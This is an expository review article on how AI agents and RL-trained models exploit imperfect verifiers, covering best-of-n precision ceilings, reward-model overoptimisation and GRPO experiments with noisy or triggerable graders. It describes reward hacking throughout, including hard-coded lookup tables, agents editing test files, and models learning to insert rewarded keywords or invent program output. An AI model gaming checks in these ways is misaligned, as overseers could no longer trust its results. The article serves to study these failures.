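# Adversarial optimisation and the verification of AI agents' outputs

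## What a verifier is and how optimisation finds its errors

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores what the agent produces: a suite of software tests, a fixed rule, a second AI model, a human reviewer, or a program that checks mathematical proofs. Developers use verifiers during training, when the score becomes the reward that shapes the model, and afterwards, to decide which outputs to keep. In both cases the verifier substitutes for a more careful judgement that would be impractical to make every time, so its score is a proxy reward. The true reward is the score the output should get given what the designer intended, and usually nobody can compute it directly.

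A verifier can accept a wrong output, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Suppose a programmer wants a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and writes three tests: 2023 should give "no", 2024 "yes" and 2000 "yes". A function that returns "yes" for every year divisible by four passes all three, a false positive, because it is wrong about 1900: century years are leap years only when divisible by 400. The tests would produce a false negative if they rejected a correct function for returning "true" instead of "yes". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives an example from mathematics: a checker that compares strings of text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

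A function that contains only a table of the years 2023, 2024 and 2000 and their expected answers also passes. The divisible-by-four function is a genuine but mistaken attempt at the task, while the table is not an attempt at all. Both pass all three tests, so the results don't distinguish either from a correct program. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, which means scoring well with the verifier without doing the intended task.

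### Three kinds of optimisation pressure

Whether such errors matter depends on how hard a process pushes outputs towards a high score. The simplest way to do this is to ask a model for many answers and keep one that passes. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1 in 50 wrong answers. If half the model's attempts are correct, 1,000 attempts yield 500 correct passes and about 10 wrong ones, so about 98% of accepted answers are right. If only 1 attempt in 1,000 is correct, the same verifier passes 1 correct answer and about 20 wrong ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematical reasoning, where the share of wrong answers among those that pass rises with the number of samples a problem needs.

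Reinforcement learning optimises against the verifier by changing the model itself. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to one problem, and the verifier gives each a score, often just 1 or 0. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the policy to make above-average answers more likely. As Gupta and Joshi put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. If the policy makes four attempts at the leap-year function, all of them wrong, and only the one with the lookup table passes, that attempt scores 1, the others score 0, and the update makes lookup tables a little more likely.

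The third kind of pressure arises inside a single task, with no change to the model. An agent with a command line can run the tests, read which one failed, edit its program and run them again until they pass. Each failure message gives the agent information about what the tests measure. The agent may also be able to read or change the test files. If it can change them, the verifier includes every file and permission around the tests as well as the tests themselves, which gives the agent much more to exploit.

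In all of these processes, false negatives and false positives have different effects. A false negative discards a correct answer, which wastes effort, but the process continues. A false positive ends the search or earns the reward, so the wrong outputs that survive over many rounds are the ones the verifier wrongly accepts.

### In what sense the pressure is adversarial

Optimisation can exploit a verifier's errors even if the agent has no intent to deceive. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that when an overseer supplies the training signal, exploiting the overseer is part of the training objective. The adversary may simply be gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps towards a better score.

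The word "adversarial" here describes the outputs that reach the verifier. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary outputs is an average, but an optimised agent's outputs concentrate where the verifier gives high scores, including any region where those scores are undeserved. The verifier therefore needs to be reliable in its worst cases. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) likewise equates robustness to optimisers with adversarial robustness. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies "adversarial Goodhart" only to a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and describes the models in its own experiments as too weak to do so.

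According to the FAR.AI essay, the pressure on a verifier depends on whether its output feeds directly into training and on how much the agent knows about it, from a rough idea of the method to full access to the verifier's code. A check that developers use only for evaluation faces less pressure. It still faces some if they abort a training run or change the run's settings because of the check, since they are then selecting on it.

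The term "Goodhart" comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the collapse. Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If the measured score is M = G + noise, where G is the real goal, then picking the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for favourable noise, so the winner's real quality tends to fall short of its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, as when a storm exceeds a wind gauge's design limits. In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between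 measure and goal, as when a teacher raises students' marks without teaching them more.

Adversarial Goodhart adds a second party with goals of its own. One version, the "cobra effect", is named after a perhaps legendary episode in colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In this version the regulator creates the incentive, and Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The agent then raises the metric through some cause that the regulator overlooked. Training on a verifier's score fits this description closely. The overlooked cause could be a test file that the agent edits instead of fixing its program.

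*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) formally defines the danger. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. The leap-year tests are hackable in this sense. A function that accepts years divisible by four but rejects all century years is wrong only once in four centuries, but 2000 is one of its errors, so it passes only two of the three tests. The useless lookup table passes all three, so it scores higher than the more accurate function. However, the definition requires only that such a pair exist, and a particular training run may never find the worse policy.

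### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

In the leap-year example, the written criterion of following the modern calendar's rule for every year was sound, but the tests measured it badly. A fourth test, for 1900, would have caught the divisible-by-four function. Now suppose the customer is a historian with an archive from around 1500. Europe then used the Julian calendar, in which 1500 was a leap year, but it isn't one under the modern rule. A program can satisfy the written criterion, and a verifier can correctly report that it does, but the historian will still get wrong dates. The criterion has a specification gap, which is the part of what people want that the written test, rubric or formal statement leaves out.

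Gupta and Joshi separate the two because a better judge fixes only the first. The Qwen Team (2026) draws a similar distinction for coding tasks in *The Verification Horizon*, judging separately whether an instruction expresses the intended task and whether the tests match the instruction. The second question was harder for the team's AI judge, which had to work out from the source code what the tests cover. Writing a complete instruction is also difficult, because people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes an omission. What counts as an error can change with the designer's goal. A correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning is a success if the designer cares only about final answers, but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

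### Why a model can learn only some errors

Two verifiers with the same error rate can behave very differently under training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on the content of the question or answer, for example when a verifier accepts anything containing a certain keyword, or any number close enough to the right one.

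If a grader accepts one wrong answer in ten at random, every wrong answer receives an average reward of 0.1. The accepted answers share no feature that the model could learn to repeat, so training still favours correct answers on average, as long as they pass more often than wrong ones. Suppose instead that the grader accepts only the wrong answers that begin with "Certainly", and that these initially make up a tenth of all wrong answers. The error rate starts out the same, but a wrong answer now receives a reward of 1 if it begins with the word and 0 otherwise. The model can learn to use the word every time, and as it does so the error rate rises from 10% towards 100%. Systematic false negatives also affect what the model learns, usually leading it to avoid whatever triggers the rejection, even though the trigger may be harmless.

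A systematic false positive is dangerous only if the policy can exploit it. Gupta and Joshi call one exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce doing so. A trigger that is a long string of characters the policy never writes will never earn a reward. A wrong entry in an answer key affects only one question, which the policy did not choose and cannot make appear again.

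These limits apply to learning but not to selection, which can exploit a verifier's errors even when they follow no pattern. Anyone who draws a thousand answers and keeps the ones the verifier accepts will also keep any random false positives. Similarly, an agent facing a flaky test, which passes or fails by chance, can rerun it until it passes.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Training and selecting with verifiers relies on an old intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. The best-known formal version of this intuition is the P vs NP problem in the theory of computation. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* page illustrates it with four hundred students who apply for one hundred dormitory places, and a dean who lists pairs of students that must not both get in. Checking a proposed hundred only requires comparing it with the dean's list, but finding a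 valid hundred by trying every combination is hopeless because the combinations outnumber the atoms in the known universe. In 1971, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently asked whether all problems with easily checked answers (NP) are also easy to solve (P). Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's strategy for alignment research, applies the intuition to supervising AI. Much of its support comes from everyday experience, such as buyers comparing phones they could never build. It also cites peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and twelve to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because committees that reject most papers will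 often agree by chance, and two committees can share a blind spot. The essay concedes that adversarially constructed inputs may be much harder to evaluate. It adds that if a suspect program is too risky to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

The ratio also varies widely between tasks. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, puts sudoku at the favourable end and the addition of two 900-digit numbers in the middle, where checking takes as long as doing. At the other end is a novel diet, which can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test. Preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases can move a task towards the favourable end by making later checks quicker. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If so, training effort will concentrate on tasks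 that are easy to score, and their verifiers will face the most optimisation pressure.

The intuition that work is easier to check than to produce covers more than its formal version, which concerns NP, the class of problems whose solutions are by definition easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. In practice, a client can send back work that is too complicated to check. This helps only if the client notices the problem, and optimisation against the client's check favours faults that the check misses.

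In June 2026 the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* claimed that coding agents are reversing the intuition that checking a solution is easier than producing one, because strong models now write complex candidate programs with little difficulty and reliably verifying them has become the harder problem. The team argues that every verifier is only a proxy for human intent and that training widens the gap between the two. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what users want. AI judges cover more but become less reliable as the model they grade grows stronger, and expert review does not scale. The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve. This is consistent with the dormitory example, where the dean's list completely states what counts as correct. The disagreement is over how much real work can be specified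 that completely, and whether people can repair verifiers as fast as agents find their errors.

The nine cases that follow range from verifiers whose errors the experimenters planted to live evaluations in which nobody knew the loopholes beforehand. Some optimise by drawing more samples, others by training or by letting an agent work freely on the tests. The verifiers run from a single keyword rule, through panels of AI judges, to programs that accept a proof only if every step follows.

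## Choosing from many sampled answers with an imperfect check

Sampling many answers and submitting one that passes the verifier does not change the model, so a short calculation can predict how much extra attempts will help and at what point the verifier's errors cancel the benefit.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem, a technique known as repeated sampling. They tested it on benchmarks including SWE-bench Lite, where a model edits real software projects to fix reported bugs and each edit is checked with the project's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, when the best single-attempt system managed 43%. The 56% figure counts a bug as fixed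 if any of the 250 edits passes the benchmark's tests. A developer with a new bug usually has no such tests and must choose among the edits using a weaker check.

### Coverage and success

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. Success is the share for which the submitted answer is correct. The two are equal only if the verifier picks a correct answer whenever one has been sampled.

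A model can generate correct answers to far more problems than a selection method gets right. Brown and colleagues sampled answers to 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark and tried three ways of choosing one: the most common final answer, the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those ratings. As the number of samples per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of the three selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the same samples in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and puts the accuracy of the majority vote at about 43%.

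A majority vote stops improving with more samples because it always submits the most common answer. If the right answer turns up in 1% of samples and a particular mistake in 30%, drawing more samples only makes the mistake more certain to win. Brown and colleagues read 105 right answers to grade-school word problems and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. At least on easier problems, then, the rare right answers weren't just lucky guesses, and a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to recognise.

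The gap between a verifier's choice and a perfect choice persists with newer models and verifiers. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) compares ways of choosing among programs that Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, wrote for the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. A random choice was right 74.7% of the time. With 8 programs to choose from, a published AI verifier was right 81.6% of the time, and a perfect choice would have been right 88.0% of the time. With 64 programs, the verifier reached 82.9% and a perfect choice 92.6%. The extra programs therefore raised the perfect-choice figure by 4.6 points but the verifier's by only 1.3. These gaps are approximate, because the verifier's scores and the perfect-choice figures come from separately generated sets of programs.

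Asking a small model to choose among its own answers can be worse than taking a majority vote. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters did this in four settings and scored 8 to 17 points below a majority vote over the same answers. A bug in the scoring code initially hid this result by replacing each model's choice with the majority answer. Nothing in the results looked wrong, and the researchers found the bug only when they calculated the verifier's accuracy separately.

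### The precision ceiling

Iyengar derives a formula for the success rate when the verifier either accepts or rejects each answer. For a single task, let p be the probability that the model solves it in one attempt, t the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt produces a correct answer that passes with probability a = tp, and a passing answer, correct or not, with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

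For the procedure to succeed, at least one of the N answers must pass. Each attempt fails to pass with probability 1 − s, so this happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. The submitted answer must also be correct. If the choice among the passing answers is random, this has probability a/s, however many of them there are. Multiplying the two gives:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the chance of success approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. This limit is the precision ceiling. The formula also covers a procedure that submits the first answer to pass, since waiting for more passing answers doesn't raise the chance of success. In Iyengar's simulations on competitive programming problems, stopping at the first pass saved 5% to 25% of the sampling budget with about the same success rate.

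Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If the model solves a task on 20% of attempts, the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted is a = 0.18, and the chance that it is accepted at all is s = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. The chance that the submitted answer is correct then has a ceiling of 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, and ten samples give 66%. If the model solves the task on only 2% of attempts, a falls to 0.018 and s to 0.116, and the ceiling is about 16%. A hundred samples would contain a correct answer 87% of the time, but the submitted answer would be correct only about 16% of the time. The table shows how these results change with a stricter verifier.

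| Solve rate p | False-acceptance rate f | Coverage, 10 samples | Success, 10 samples | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 89% | 66% | 69% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 18% | 11% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 89% | 84% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 18% | 16% | 65% |

The ceiling falls so steeply because passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a fixed factor, t/f, which is 9 in the first two rows. This raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4 on the easier task, and from 1 to 49 to 9 to 49 on the harder one. An answer that passes the same verifier is therefore much less likely to be correct on the harder task, which also needs more samples.

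Cutting f from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the factor to 90 and the ceiling on the easier task from 69% to about 96%. Keeping f at 0.1 and raising t from 0.9 to 1 would lift the ceiling only to 71%. False negatives still lower the ceiling unless f is zero, because rejecting correct answers leaves a larger share of wrong ones among those that pass. With f at 0.1, halving t to 0.45 would lower the ceiling to 53%.

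Verifiers do reject correct answers in practice. Brown and colleagues ran the tests from CodeContests, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit of a test suite for coding agents that found 28 defects in the verifiers, of which 24 were false negatives and 2 were false positives. The auditors had first blamed the model in all but one case. The count may understate false positives, because people are more likely to investigate a failed test than a passed one.

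How strict a verifier should be also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar examined an AI verifier that estimates the probability that a software fix is correct. With one attempt per issue, rejecting every fix rated below 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and there was nothing else to submit. With two attempts, a lenient threshold worked better than none, and with four or more, a stricter one was worthwhile.

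Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derived the same limit differently. They treat selection as changing the model's distribution of answers, with a cap on how far the new distribution may differ from the original. As they relax the cap, the shortfall from perfect selection levels off at f(1 − p)/s, which depends only on p, t and f and equals the gap between the ceiling a/s and 100%. In experiments with two Qwen3 models, the measured shortfall levelled off as predicted, at a lower value for the larger model because it solved more problems per attempt.

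### Weak models and short test suites

The ceiling result comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which tested a popular hope that a cheap model with enough attempts could match an expensive one. The researchers used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python exercises whose original tests check only a few inputs. Others had already written much larger test suites for the same exercises, so Stroebl and colleagues could use the original tests as the verifier and the larger suites as the standard of correctness. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

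Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often, and the relationship was nearly linear across several families of models. If a strong model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, and only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are right, the weak model can't match the strong one even with unlimited attempts, because its accuracy can't exceed 80%. Several of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested were unable to match GPT-4o, then one of the strongest available, for this reason. The pattern came mostly from exercises with poor tests. On nearly half of the HumanEval exercises and 40% of the MBPP ones, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were right, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on those exercises.

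The wrong programs were mostly ordinary mistakes that the short test suites could not detect. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's solution also removed everything after the decimal point. The original tests used only whole numbers, so it passed. Another solution sorted a list of number words correctly but dropped repeats. A third was too slow on large inputs. Programs that passed wrongly also followed instructions about variable names, line length and comments less often than correct programs did, which neither set of tests measured. If the original tests had been used both to select and to grade programs, none of these problems would have shown up in the scores.

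Stroebl and colleagues point out that the ceiling rises to 100% if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0). The probability of success within N attempts is then 1 − (1 − tp)^N. False negatives only increase the number of attempts needed, provided the verifier accepts some correct answers. A program that checks formal proofs comes close to this case.

### When more samples make things worse

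In the formula, success never falls as N increases, partly because a wrong answer and no answer count as equally bad. But in software, a hidden bug can be much worse than an admission of failure. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a reward of 1 to each correct submission, a penalty to each wrong one, and 0 when no program passed. They then calculated the average reward for every limit on attempts up to 200, with no penalty for the attempts themselves.

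The best limit on the number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. For some models, including the Code Llama family, errors increased only slowly with the number of attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed.

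A later attempt is riskier than an earlier one, even though each is an independent draw, because tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy (solved on 87% of attempts), 42% are hard (solved on 13%), and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. An accepted program is then right 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. The first attempt produces a passing program for 90% of the easy tasks, so most of the tasks left for later attempts are hard. In this model the best number of attempts is at most three.

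Even when wrong answers carry no penalty, the success rate can also fall as more answers are sampled, if the procedure submits the one with the highest score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early example in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school maths problems, labelled them by whether the final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. With 100 samples per test problem, choosing the top-scoring solution let a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperform one with 175 billion that answered once. The success rate rose until about 400 samples per problem, then began to fall. The researchers suggest that a longer search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier.

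Iyengar's analysis shows that when the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, success depends on the average precision of everything it accepts. When the highest-scoring answer is chosen instead, success approaches the precision of the very top scores as the number of samples grows. That precision can be higher or lower than the average, depending on the task. Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers, selected the right answer 86% to 93% of the time on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject AI judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it selected the right answer only about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to one judge. Cobbe and colleagues reduced their dependence on the single top score by letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 samples and about 30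 with 3,200.

### Stronger models' mistakes pass more often

A stronger model can seem easier or harder to check, depending on which error rate one measures. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar used their data to measure f, the share of wrong programs that passed. On HumanEval, f rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between ability and f is 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

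Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier finding, but the two rates have different denominators. In these results, stronger models have a higher share of wrong programs that pass (f) but a lower share of passing programs that are wrong. Both can be true at once. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, a weak model solves 10% of attempts with f at 1.5%, and a strong one solves 90% with f at 31%. Out of 1,000 attempts, the weak model has 100 correct passes and about 14 wrong ones, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model has 900 correct passes and 31 wrong ones, so only 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

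The strong model is therefore the safer choice on average, but not necessarily on tasks it rarely solves. If the same values of f applied to tasks that each model solved only 2% of the time, the ceiling would be 58% for the weak model and 6% for the strong one. The strong model has the higher f, probably because its failures are near misses, such as a program that works except on an empty list, and a short test suite is bad at catching those.

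For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar finds a simpler explanation. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from Llama-3.1-8B. Iyengar then reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The difference disappeared, with only 9 of 19 still accepting more wrong answers from the larger model. The reward models had been giving the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong, and a higher passing score corrects for that. A test suite has no passing score to adjust, so the remedy is to write more tests. In either case, an error rate measured on one model's answers may be badly wrong for its successor's.

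### How far the formula holds

The formula assumes that attempts at a given task are independent, and Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers could make it inaccurate, especially for large N. An agent that reads the error messages from one attempt before making the next violates this assumption more seriously. It uses later attempts to address whatever the verifier rejected, so neither p nor f stays the same from one attempt to the next.

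Average rates can also mislead, because tasks differ widely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem on 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but the real figure is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than it would if failures were independent, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing in Gemma-7B added 1.6 points, whereas independent failures would have given 5. Verifier errors also vary between tasks. On most CodeContests problems the public tests accept no wrong programs, but on a few they accept many. The formula therefore has to be applied to each task before averaging the results.

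Iyengar tested the formula's forecasts by fitting it to a few samples per task and predicting success with far more. With a simulated verifier and up to 8,192 samples, its predictions were off by 1.9 points on average, against 7.6 for a standard curve that assumes steady growth. However, the simulated verifier was built so that its errors follow the formula's assumptions. With real tests, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points on CodeContests and 0.4 on HumanEval, and the standard curve was more accurate when the answer with the highest score was chosen. There is good evidence that accept-or-reject checks have a ceiling, but its height on a new task is hard to predict without labelled examples.

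The same arithmetic applies when developers build training data by sampling many solutions and keeping those that pass a verifier. At the rates in the worked example, if the model solves a task 2% of the time, about 84% of the solutions kept for that task would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues expect such errors to limit the reasoning models trained on this data, though they did not train any themselves.

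## Training experiments in which the verifier's errors are known

In ordinary training, developers see only the proxy reward, so they cannot tell whether a rising score means that the model's work is improving or only that the model is getting better at passing the checker. Researchers can distinguish the two in controlled experiments by tracking the true reward alongside the proxy. They either add errors to a checker that is almost always right, or train against a weak checker while a better one scores the same outputs without influencing the training.

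### A small reward model that imitates a large one

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, reports an early experiment of this kind. It examines how far researchers can optimise a language model against a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Measuring this with people would have taken too many judgements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

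They used two methods: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. As a measure of optimisation they used the KL divergence, which is zero when the optimised model gives every answer the same probability as the original and grows as the two move apart. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the change in the gold score:

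best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation cancels them. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In best-of-n sampling, d grows slowly with n, from about 2.4 at 1,000 samples to only 3.2 at 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

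Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and for reinforcement learning only β had to change. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy much sooner. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early.

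Regressional Goodhart, which requires only noise, cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a higher proxy score still predicts a higher gold score, so such noise can only slow the rise. The proxy's errors must therefore follow some other pattern. For example, they may get worse on answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences were the standard of quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiment varied the amount of preference data but did not yield an explicit law for its effect.

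### Random errors and the factor J

Where answers can be checked, developers often replace the reward model with a test suite or an answer key. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which calculates an advantage for each answer: its reward minus its group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

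If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two passing answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

Now suppose the verifier makes random errors. A correct answer earns 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

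J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Subtracting the group's average reward removes whatever correct and wrong answers earn in common, so the policy can learn only from the difference between their average rewards, J. With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.7. If half the answers are correct, the group's average reward is 0.55, which puts correct answers 0.35 above it on average and wrong ones 0.35 below. With a perfect verifier the distance would be 0.5, so the signal is 70% as strong before division by the standard deviation.

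J equals t − f in the notation used for sampling, but the precision ceiling for sampling depends on the ratio t/f. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, selecting outputs with a verifier that has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 raises success to at most about 16%. The same verifier has a J of 0.8, which is in principle enough to train the model to near-perfect accuracy, because training averages over many verdicts and random errors cancel out.

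*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an equation for p, the share of wrong answers. In the equation's simplest form, p changes at a rate proportional to −(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)², where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other factors are never negative, so the model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. A smaller positive J only slows learning, and Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps. The equation also implies that a model that never produces a correct answer (p = 1) can't start learning, however good the verifier is.

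The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, and the researchers then flipped some of them at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
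| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results match the predicted directions. They don't show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one, because training stopped after two passes through the problems. With a KL penalty, the noisy runs wouldn't catch up even in theory, because the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that point depends on J.

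At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation may explain this. At an accuracy of about 13%, a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones passes about 74% of all answers. A verifier that accepts 30% of correct answers and no wrong ones passes about 4%. Rewards vary less in the second case, so the division makes the signal more than twice as strong as in the first. By the same formula, false negatives would do more harm than false positives once most answers are correct.

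### Errors that the policy can trigger

The calculation assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of passing. Egashira and colleagues removed that assumption in an otherwise similar experiment. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with exact answers, using a verifier that made one chosen kind of error. The table shows how often the trained models' first answers to new problems were right. Before training, the figures were 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

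| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any number within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

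Training changed the models' answers beyond adding the rewarded word. Models rewarded for "python" learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output, while those rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. Accuracy levelled off because almost every answer soon passed, right or wrong, and the advantages in each group were all zero.

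The collapse shows a limit of J. This verifier never rejects a correct answer, so J cannot fall below zero, and the equation would predict slow learning at worst. But the equation uses the average reward of all wrong answers, while wrong answers containing "python" earned full reward. Imitating a program was also easier to learn than arithmetic.

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing it would receive from a perfect verifier. The value is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest. They then trained OLMo3-7B once with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the verifier rewarded "reason step by", which appears in the instructions, the model repeated the instructions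 and never gave an answer. Rewarding "to the result", which is common in correct solutions, produced a plateau at 68%. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared during training and did no damage.

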